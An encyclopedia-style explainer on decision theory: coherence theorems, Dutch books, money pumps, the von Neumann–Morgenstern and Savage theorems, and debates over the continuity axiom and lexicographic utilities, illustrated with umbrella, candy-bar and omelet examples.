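# Coherence theorems, Dutch books and money-pump arguments

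## Preferences, probabilities and the kinds of coherence result

Coherence theorems, Dutch books and money pumps are results and arguments about how an agent's beliefs and preferences ought to fit together. They belong to decision theory, which studies how an agent (usually a person, but possibly a firm or a machine) should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of them bear on expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent has beliefs that obey the laws of probability and prefers whichever option is best on average, judged by its own values and weighted by those probabilities. Philosophers and economists have used the results to defend the theory for about a century. More recently, writers on AI risk have used them to forecast how advanced AI systems will behave. The results differ in what they assume and what they prove, which is easy to miss when they all go by one name.

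### Deciding whether to take an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic terms with the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Outcomes are the things the walker ultimately cares about: ending up dry with nothing to carry, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. States are features of the world that affect the outcome but are outside the walker's control, in this case rain and no rain. An act is an option whose outcome depends on the state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, leaves the walker wet if it rains and dry with nothing to carry if it does not.

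| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered (5) | dry, encumbered (5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (0) | dry, free (10) |

The 0.6 at the top is the walker's credence in rain, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A lottery, by contrast, is a set of outcomes with a known probability for each. If a perfectly reliable forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, leaving the umbrella behind is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of "wet" and a 0.4 chance of "dry and free". Some theorems concern lotteries, while others concern acts, for which the agent has to supply the probabilities.

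A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options, and its basic notion is "at least as preferred as". The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y, but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between them when each is at least as preferred as the other. It is also possible that neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Suppose the walker could wear a heavy raincoat instead. The umbrella occupies a hand, the coat is hot, and the walker has no preference between them. Now suppose the umbrella is in a cloakroom that charges ten pence to return it. The umbrella with the charge is a souring of the original option, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If the walker was indifferent before, they now prefer the coat. But they may still have no preference, because the charge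 doesn't settle how being hot compares with having a hand occupied. A lack of preference that persists when one option becomes slightly better or worse is a preferential gap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) stipulates that this insensitivity distinguishes gaps from indifference, and gives a reason for wanting some such criterion. If we relabelled every indifference as a gap for an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit and the distinction would make no practical difference.

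Whether preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this view automatically satisfies completeness, the axiom that, of any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. The walker, for example, must leave the house with something. The souring test gives some reason to doubt this, because a walker who sometimes picks the coat and sometimes the umbrella, and keeps doing so after the ten-pence charge, is not choosing as an indifferent person would. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, which allows for gaps because a person can fail to have a judgment.

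Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome. The numbers in brackets in the table are the walker's utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(the outcome of the act in s)

For a lottery the formula is the same, with the stated probabilities in place of credences. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So this walker should take it. (The calculation supposes that carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. Decision theorists disagree about cases where an agent's act is evidence about the state.)

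Suppose a second walker assigns utilities of 4 to "encumbered", 2 to "wet" and 8 to "free". The order of the three outcomes is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Utilities must therefore carry more information than a ranking. The extra information can be measured using lotteries, a method the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s. For each walker, there is some chance of "free" at which a gamble between "free" and "wet" is exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. That chance is one half for the first walker, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10, and one third for the second, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of "free", which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second.

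Only these relative distances are meaningful. Doubling the first walker's utilities and adding three to each gives 13, 3 and 23, but leaves the walker's preferences unchanged. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the two sets of numbers that one walker minds getting wet more than the other.

### Four kinds of result

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing some quantity. The simplest one covers a finite set of options and needs only completeness and transitivity, the axiom that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Together these axioms guarantee that the options can be ranked in a single order, possibly with ties, and numbered by position. If the preferences contain a cycle or a gap, no numbering will match them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem extends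 the idea to lotteries. It adds two axioms and shows that there are utilities whose probability-weighted averages reproduce the agent's whole ranking. Leonard Savage's theorem does the same for acts, but derives the probabilities as well as the utilities from the agent's preferences. For example, a walker who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

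The conclusion of a representation theorem is about preferences and, in Savage's case, also about beliefs insofar as preferences reveal them. It is not about loss or exploitation. The theorem also does not imply that the agent calculates expected utility, since someone who has never heard of expected utility can have preferences that can be represented as maximizing it.

Exploitation arguments involve an adversary, who may be imaginary. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose whatever happens. A walker with credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain can be offered such a set. A money pump is a series of trades, each in line with the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Dutch books support conclusions only about beliefs, and money pumps only about preferences. For example,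 a walker whose credences obey every law of probability may still rank acts by their worst outcomes, and so take the umbrella however small the chance of rain. No assignment of utilities to the three outcomes reproduces that policy, because at a small enough chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility.

Both cases combine a mathematical result with an argument built on it. In a Dutch book argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the mathematical result is that for any betting odds that break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees one side a loss. To reach a conclusion about belief, one must add that an agent's credences make bets at the matching odds acceptable, and that exposure to a sure loss is a defect in the credences. One also needs the converse result, to show that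 obeying the laws would help. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at odds that obey the laws can guarantee a loss.

Money-pump arguments also require the agent to know in advance the whole series of offers it will face, and Gustafsson builds this condition into the definition. This matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

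Dominance theorems drop the adversary and compare policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Suppose that 80 per cent of rainy days begin with a cloudy morning, and so do 30 per cent of dry days. Walker A takes the umbrella only on cloudy mornings, and walker B takes it only on clear ones. With the utilities in the table, A averages 4 on rainy days and B averages 1. On dry days A averages 8.5 and B averages 6.5. B's policy is dominated, meaning worse than an available alternative in some respect or state and better in none, and one can see this without knowing how often it rains. The best-known theorem of this kind is the complete class theorem. In finite problems where agents may also randomize, it implies that every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The conclusion is about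 policies. The utilities have to be there from the start, so the theorem cannot show that an agent must have preferences orderly enough to yield them. (There are also dominance theorems that score credences for accuracy, and their conclusions are about beliefs.)

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox derived the laws of probability without using bets, preferences or policies. He started from conditions on how plausible one claim is given another. For example, the plausibility of "no rain" must depend only on the plausibility of "rain", and the plausibility of "rain and wind" must depend only on how plausible rain is and how plausible wind is given rain. Conditions like these, together with some technical assumptions, imply that the agent's degrees of plausibility can be rescaled into probabilities. The result concerns only beliefs, so an agent could meet Cox's conditions without wanting anything.

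### History

Ramsey had most of these ideas in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He outlined axioms from which both utilities and credences would follow, without giving a full proof, and remarked in passing that someone whose credences broke the laws of probability could have a book made against them. Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument independently a few years later and gave it its classic statement in *La prévision* (1937). Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms for lotteries in 1944, and Savage published his theorem for acts in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. The first money pump appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) described a Mr. S., whose preferences among three academic jobs form a cycle, and a department head who charges him for every switch. They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey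 of the RAND Corporation. They probably did not mean it as the argument it later became, since their main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally at all, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

### Three claims under one word

De Finetti called credences coherent when no Dutch book is possible against them. Many authors now use the word for credences that obey the laws of probability, and the Dutch book theorem and its converse make the two definitions nearly equivalent. In discussions of AI, a "coherent" agent is usually one whose behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility, which is a far stronger condition. The word also covers three different kinds of claim.

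One kind of coherence result is a theorem showing that preferences that satisfy certain axioms have a particular numerical description. Anyone can check the proof, and accepting it doesn't commit them to the axioms.

Another claim is that rationality requires the axioms, and this needs a separate argument for each one. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement because they think rationality constrains the judgments people have but doesn't oblige them to have one about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking any other requirement. Gustafsson defends all four of the axioms behind expected utility theory, though he concedes that he has only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity. His arguments also rest on premises about choice over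 time, including the premise that what it is rational to do at a given step depends only on the options still ahead. Someone who rejects that premise can reject his conclusions and still accept every representation theorem.

The remaining claim is a prediction that some class of real agents will satisfy the axioms. Expected utility theory mispredicts many of the choices people make in real life. This does not settle how people ought to choose, just as common mistakes in addition do not settle what the sum is. Even if rationality does require the axioms, concluding that people, companies or AI systems will come to obey them requires a separate premise, such as that training or competition eliminates agents that lose money without getting anything in return.

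The normative and descriptive readings have been hard to separate from the beginning. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological account of credence in his earlier essay with one on which the laws of probability are a condition of consistency. Both readings also require a decision about what counts as evidence of a preference. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that if a preference is just a single choice at a single moment, no series of choices can show that someone's preferences are cyclic, because the person may have changed their mind between choices. For example, someone who takes an umbrella on Monday but leaves it at home on Tuesday, in the same weather, may have inconsistent preferences or may have got tired of carrying it. Davidson and colleagues preferred to treat preferences as dispositions that last for some time, with particular choices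 as evidence for them.

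## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took an agent's preferences over lotteries as given and asked when a single utility function could reproduce them. In its modern form, their theorem starts from a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. One can mix two lotteries to make a third: pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p, where X and Z may be outcomes or lotteries themselves. The agent's preference relation over all of these must satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for every lottery. The other two are:

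- Independence: for any X, Y and Z, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as preferred as pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that the agent strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

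*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the continuity axiom differently, requiring some probability at which the agent is indifferent between Y and a mixture of X and Z. The two versions are equivalent given the other three axioms.

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries X and Y:

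X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

It is easy to show that if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy the axioms. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. The expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Z is p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z). Mixing X and Y with the same Z therefore multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p but doesn't change which is greater, as independence requires. Continuity holds because any number strictly between two others is a weighted average of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, give the example of 7, which lies between 10 and 2 and equals 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2. Slightly more weight on the 10 gives a number above 7, and slightly less gives a number below it.

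### Constructing the utilities

The other direction is harder, because we have to build u out of nothing but preferences. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, a set of lecture notes, does this by measuring everything against the best and worst options. Call the best outcome B and the worst W. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that both exist, and with independence they also guarantee that no lottery is better than B or worse than W. (If the agent is indifferent between B and W, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome a utility of 0.)

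Between two lotteries that can only result in B or W, the agent must prefer the one with the higher chance of B. For instance, raising the chance of B from 0.5 to 0.7 replaces W with B in a fifth of cases and leaves the rest unchanged, so by independence it is an improvement.

If an outcome x is worse than B and better than W, the agent prefers x to the lottery pB + (1 − p)W when p is 0, and prefers the lottery when p is 1. By completeness it can compare the two at every p in between, so there is a threshold t below which it prefers x and above which it prefers the lottery. If it preferred x at t, then by continuity it would also prefer x at some slightly higher p, and t would not be the threshold. The same reasoning rules out a preference for the lottery at t, so the agent is indifferent between x and tB + (1 − t)W. We call t the utility of x, and give B a utility of 1 and W a utility of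 0.

It remains to deal with lotteries over many outcomes. Take a lottery that gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, and replace each outcome with the gamble between B and W that the agent considers exactly as good. By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent, and by transitivity so does the whole series of replacements. The lottery we end up with can only result in B or W, and its chance of B is

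p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of B, it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and the proof is complete. (The last step treats a gamble in two stages as the same thing as a single gamble with the same overall chances. The theorem builds this in by identifying a lottery with its probabilities, so it has no room for someone who enjoys the suspense of the extra stage.)

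For example, suppose a traveller has to catch a ferry and might arrive on time, arrive an hour late, or be stranded overnight. The traveller is indifferent between being an hour late for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of being on time and a 0.2 chance of being stranded. The utilities are then 1 for on time, 0.8 for an hour late and 0 for stranded. Two routes are available:

| | On time (1) | An hour late (0.8) | Stranded (0) | Expected utility |
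|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Inland road | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The coast road is as good as a gamble with a 0.74 chance of arriving on time and a 0.26 chance of being stranded. The inland road is as good as the same gamble with a 0.78 chance of arriving on time, so the traveller should go inland. If the traveller minded lateness more and gave arriving an hour late a utility of 0.6, the expected utilities would be 0.68 for the coast road and 0.61 for the inland road, and the traveller should take the coast road. The two roads are equally good when arriving an hour late has a utility of about 0.73.

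### What the numbers do and do not measure

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. To see how much else is arbitrary, suppose v is any other function whose expected values reproduce the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between x and a gamble with a u(x) chance of B, so v must give both the same value:

v(x) = u(x) × v(B) + (1 − u(x)) × v(W) = [v(B) − v(W)] × u(x) + v(W)

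The agent prefers B to W, so the number in square brackets is positive, and it is the same for every x. Hence v is just u multiplied by a positive constant, with another constant added. In the other direction, if we multiply u by a positive number a and add b, every expected utility becomes a × EU + b, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the order of the lotteries stays the same. Utility is therefore unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. (This applies only to functions whose averages reproduce the ranking. We could also cube every lottery's expected utility without disturbing the order, but the result for a lottery would no longer be the average of the results for its outcomes.)

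Temperature scales have the same freedom. 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a negative utility doesn't mean that an outcome is bad, and a utility of 0.8 doesn't mean that an outcome is 80 per cent as good as the best one.

The same freedom prevented a comparison of the two walkers with the umbrella, and it also undermines any attempt to share things out by utility. If one traveller would gain 0.2 from the last seat on a faster coach and another would gain 0.5, multiplying the first traveller's utilities by ten reverses the order without changing anyone's preferences. Comparing or adding up utilities across people requires a further judgment about how the scales line up, which the theorem doesn't supply.

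The axioms leave open how utility rises with money, so the theorem does not require a rational agent to be risk-neutral, which would mean valuing a money gamble at its average payout. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the amount won. An even chance of £10,000 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is also the utility of £2,500. The agent would therefore prefer £3,000 for certain to this gamble, even though the gamble pays £5,000 on average. The agent could be called neutral about risks to utility itself, but only by construction, because we derive its utilities from its preferences among gambles. The axioms do exclude some forms of caution, such as the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described, which violate independence and so fit no utility function.

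### Risking death for a second candy bar

The continuity axiom has substantial consequences, although it looks like a technicality and is used for only one purpose in the proof. Gustafsson introduces these consequences with an example from the economist Armen Alchian. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. You then violate continuity, which requires that, for some chance of death above zero, you prefer the gamble on two bars to one bar for certain.

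A common reply is that people accept such gambles all the time. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* describes someone who crosses back over a street to pick up a dropped £5 note, at some risk of being run over. *Normative vs. descriptive* (2010) describes a class discussion of a 0.00001 chance of death. One student noted that this is roughly the chance of dying in a car crash in any three weeks. For Julie, a classmate who drove less than average and never drunk, it was perhaps the chance over six months. She already accepted that risk for the convenience of driving, which raised the question of whether she could say the convenience was worth $10,000 to her. The exercise suggests that people put lives and money on a common scale whether they like it or not, even if they state different preferences in the classroom.

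This is fairly strong evidence about what people do, though Stefánsson notes that the danger may not even occur to someone who steps into the road. It is a much weaker defence of continuity as a requirement of rationality. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that the question is whether *refusing* such risks must be unreasonable, and the fact that most of us accept them doesn't show that it is.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take more seriously the worry that repeated refusals add up. Suppose someone turns down a million offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. They have given up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a decision can be reasonable in a single case even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. I doubt this reply helps anyone who actually faces the million offers, though it does defend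 a single refusal.

Another argument for continuity starts from cases where hardly anyone objects to it. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a series of incomes that begins above $1 million a year and falls a dollar at a time to nothing. A risk of losing one dollar seems worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one, so each income should be exactly as good as some gamble between its two neighbours. Temkin used the series to cast doubt on transitivity. His proof was flawed, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz supply a better one, which counts against rejecting continuity.

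Suppose there are five outcomes, from a (the best) down to e (the worst). By the small trade-offs, b is as good as a gamble between a and c, c is as good as a gamble between b and d, and d is as good as a gamble between c and e. We can replace d with its gamble inside the gamble for c, and then replace c inside the gamble for b. Independence allows the replacements and transitivity links them. So b is exactly as good as a compound gamble that might end in e and can do no better than a. If every gamble has even chances, the probability of e is 1/8. With a million one-dollar steps, the probability of the worst outcome has about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point, but it is still above zero. Someone with the second-highest income should therefore be willing to risk losing all of it for the chance of one more dollar.

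Rejecting independence is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Stefánsson gets essentially the same one from a weaker principle, that one can always make up for a slightly worse bad prize by raising the chance of the good one. He blocks it by exempting catastrophic outcomes from both the small trade-offs and the weaker principle. This requires a threshold, a dollar (or a blurry range of dollars) somewhere in the series whose loss is unlike the loss of the dollar before it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are also inclined to give up the small trade-offs, and compare the series to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

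### Utilities on more than one level

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, still maximizes expected utility, except that each outcome's utility may be a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, so each entry matters only when all the earlier ones are tied.

The candy-bar example needs only two levels of utility. Let death have utility (−1, 0), one bar (0, 1) and two bars (0, 2). A gamble with a 0.999999 chance of two bars and a 0.000001 chance of death has an expected utility of (−0.000001, 1.999998). One bar for certain has (0, 1), which is better because its first entry is higher. If two options carry the same risk of death, the one with the higher expected number of bars is better.

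No single number for the value of death would give the same preferences. If one bar is worth 1, two bars are worth 2 and death is worth minus a million, a one-in-ten-million risk of death lowers the expected value of the gamble on two bars by only 0.1, to about 1.9, which is still more than the value of one bar. However low we set the value of death, the gamble is better than one bar if the risk is small enough.

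Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single infinitely bad outcome, with ordinary continuity among the safe ones, leads to exactly this kind of two-level utility. They also state that the utilities are unique except that one can rescale and shift each level separately, and can add any multiple of a higher level to a lower one, since the addition makes no difference when the higher levels are tied. With finitely many outcomes, a finite number of levels always suffices. Infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels, and McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas describe a general construction that allows for this in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019). They also combine lexicographic levels with preferential gaps. Their example is a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable but values either infinitely more than money.

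Some researchers defend rules with this structure. Stefánsson observes that Nick Bostrom's "maxipok", the rule that we should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, violates continuity. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose putting shutdown instructions on the top level of an AI system's utilities. The difficulty is that exact ties on the top level are rare. Almost anything a person does changes their risk of death slightly, so someone with the candy-bar utilities would hardly ever get to act on a liking for candy.

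The same preferences can also be described with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The real numbers include no infinitesimals, but mathematicians can add them and keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and let death have a utility of −1, one bar ε and two bars 2ε. A gamble with a chance p of two bars and a chance 1 − p of death is worth 2pε − (1 − p). If p is any real number below 1, then 2pε is smaller than 1 − p, so the gamble has negative utility and is worse than one bar. Utilities like these are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number.

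Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a general result of this type for gambles whose payoffs depend on the state of the world. De Finetti had assumed that every gamble has a fair price in real numbers, which rules out infinitesimal differences. Pedersen and Alexander drop this assumption but keep a version of his coherence condition. They show that any complete set of preferences that meets the condition has a utility representation in some extension of the real numbers. These utilities can be written as series such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², where ε is infinitesimal. The first term where two series differ determines which is larger, so listing the coefficients again gives a lexicographic utility.

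The notation does allow probabilities to be infinitesimal as well. If the chance of death were ε² rather than a real number, the gamble on two bars would be worth slightly less than 2ε and therefore more than one bar. So the candy lover's refusal to accept *any* chance of death depends on which probabilities are allowed.

### Paying a fixed price for a vanishing chance

Given the other three axioms, there are only two ways to violate continuity. Gustafsson considers whether an exploiter can take advantage of someone who violates it, and constructs a case against each kind of violation.

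The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to agents who prefer any chance of some very good outcome, however small, to a certain modest gain. Suppose someone prefers any chance of eternal life to a certain £10. Forgoing a £10 gain is the same as starting out £10 richer and paying £10. So if such small differences in wealth don't affect their preferences, this person will pay £10 for a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. An agent who satisfies continuity would pay less and less for the same prize as the chance shrank towards zero. This person will still pay £10, and the exploiter will almost certainly keep the money without having to provide anything.

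In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the agent gives something up to remove a tiny chance of something terrible. The candy lover has two bars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of sudden death. She prefers two bars with a bite missing to one bar, and one bar to any gamble that includes death. By transitivity, she will give up the bite to remove the risk, and would do the same if the risk were a thousand times smaller.

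Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument because the agent gets a real change in its chances for its payment. In a true money pump, the agent pays for what it could have kept for free. The trade here comes to resemble that only in the limit, as the change in chances shrinks towards nothing. He therefore needs an additional principle, Limit Unexploitability, which says that a rational agent does not give up a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what it would have had anyway, minus the payment. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that one should not pay for what one could keep for free.

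Violating continuity does not always expose an agent to a sure loss. A rule called Stochastic Leximin prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of the worst outcome and, if those chances are equal, compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence and violates only continuity, yet, as Gustafsson acknowledges, no series of trades can force a sure loss on an agent who follows it.

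The obvious defence is that eternal life is infinitely better than an ordinary one, so £10 is worth paying at any odds. Gustafsson answers that such an agent should then pay any finite amount for the smallest increase in its chances, which seems fanatical. But he also grants that an infinite difference in preference may justify this behaviour, and that his argument is compelling only for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite differences. This is a large concession, because by Hausner's theorem anyone who satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity has an infinite difference somewhere in their preferences. The argument therefore has force against them only if there is an independent reason to think such differences irrational, and the pumps do not provide one.

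## Savage's theorem and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, but people rarely know them. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, and it assigns a probability to every event. An event is a set of states, so if the states distinguish drizzle from downpours, "rain" is the event that contains both.

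### Savage's seven postulates

In words, Savage's conditions on preferences over acts are:

- P1: The preference relation over acts is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever occurs. If it prefers X to Y outright, it also prefers X to Y on the supposition that it rains, unless it is certain that it won't rain.
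- P4: If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do the same with any other prize.
- P5: The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- P6: Suppose the agent strictly prefers f to g. Then for any outcome, however good or bad, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that substituting this outcome in any one of them, in either act, leaves f preferred.
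- P7: If f is at least as preferred as every outcome that g might yield, then f is at least as preferred as g, and likewise in the other direction. The same holds on the supposition that a given event occurs.

P2 is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries. It also lets us define an agent's preferences on the supposition that it rains, by comparing acts that differ only if it rains. P6 resembles continuity, and the candy lover who won't accept any chance of sudden death violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes P5 and P6 as structural axioms, meaning that the proof requires them but an agent can violate them without being irrational. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

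### From bets to probabilities and utilities

Savage defined comparative probability in terms of preferences between bets. Event E is at least as probable as event F for an agent when the agent likes a bet on E at least as much as a bet on F for the same prize. Savage's postulate P4 guarantees that this comparison doesn't depend on the prize.

Given the first five postulates, these comparisons behave much as comparisons of probability should. They are complete and transitive. No event is less probable than an impossible one, and a certain event is more probable than an impossible one. Adding to both E and F an event that overlaps with neither leaves the comparison between them unchanged. De Finetti had proposed these conditions for comparative probability, but they don't guarantee that any assignment of probabilities will match the comparisons. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More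 Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, note a counterexample from 1959, with only five states, in which the comparisons satisfy every condition but no assignment of probabilities reproduces them.

P6 closes this gap by supplying events fine enough to measure the others. For example, an agent might consider all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally probable, and consider rain more probable than any set of 614 sequences but less probable than any set of 615. Any probability function that fits these comparisons must put rain between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Twenty tosses would fix the number to within one millionth. Since the tosses can go on indefinitely, only one probability for rain fits all the comparisons.

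Savage builds nearly equally probable events out of whatever events there are, without assuming a coin that the agent considers fair. He splits an event into two parts and a leftover, where neither part is more probable than the other part and the leftover together. He then repeatedly moves pieces of the leftover into the two parts. At each step, what remains is no more probable than what he has just moved, so the leftover's probability falls by at least half. Repeating the procedure on the parts gives as many nearly equally probable events as the measurement requires.

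Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many outcomes works like a lottery. Savage's postulates imply that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and that its preferences over the resulting lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem then gives the utilities, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. The agent therefore ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The probabilities need to add up only across finitely many mutually exclusive events.

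### Acts that nobody could perform

The theorem needs far more preferences than anyone reveals in practice. The first walker, who had utilities of 0, 5 and 10, should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. If we see this walker take it, we learn only that their credence in rain is at least one half, even if we already know the utilities. To find the exact credence we need finer events, and P6 requires infinitely many of them. Savage's proof also requires that the union of any infinite sequence of events be an event, which means there must be at least as many states as real numbers. He found this requirement peculiar but saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu prove the theorem for probabilities without it, by splitting many events at once and shrinking all the leftovers together. Their version works even when the states are countable, meaning they could be numbered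 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The range of acts is harder to defend. Savage's agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. The umbrella table has two states and three outcomes, so the walker must rank nine functions, despite having only two options. One of the nine leaves the walker dry with nothing to carry if it rains, and wet if it doesn't.

These functions include the constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The proof uses them to compare outcomes, but they can be strange, as one of Savage's own examples shows. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins the other five if it is not. There must then be a constant act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. As Gaifman and Liu point out, the cook has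 to take this miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities, not just imagine it.

Money can change hands in either state, so one might replace the omelet with a sum that the cook considers just as good. Gaifman and Liu (2015) reply in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this defeats the purpose of the theory, which was supposed to evaluate outcomes other than money.

Describing outcomes less specifically doesn't help either. "I drink lemonade" can occur in any weather, but most people value it more on a hot day, so their ranking of lemonade and cocoa may change with the weather and violate P3. "I drink lemonade in hot weather" avoids that problem, but Savage's theorem then requires an act that yields this outcome in cold weather. Adding detail to outcomes makes P3 more plausible but forces the agent to rank more impossible acts.

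Gaifman and Liu's solution keeps only two constant acts, so the cook never has to consider a good omelet made with a rotten egg. Suppose one act leaves things as they are, with a utility of 0, and the other delivers a small prize, with a utility of 1. Bets on the prize are enough to derive all the probabilities. To find the utility of the omelet, suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good, and consider an act that produces the omelet if the egg is good and otherwise leaves things as they are. If the cook finds this act exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of winning the prize, the utility u of the omelet must satisfy 0.8 × u = 0.6, so u is 0.75.

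However, the result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Gaifman and Liu consider this sufficient for any decision a person could face. Savage had considered a similar argument, that a human life, rounded to the nearest microsecond, could have only finitely many lengths. He resisted it because the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. But a theory of what people's preferences reveal about their beliefs can do without infinite sets more easily than physics can, so the restriction seems minor. Their agent must still rank some odd combinations, such as an omelet if the egg is good and a prize if it is rotten, but it can at least make sense of them.

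### Small worlds and state-dependent utility

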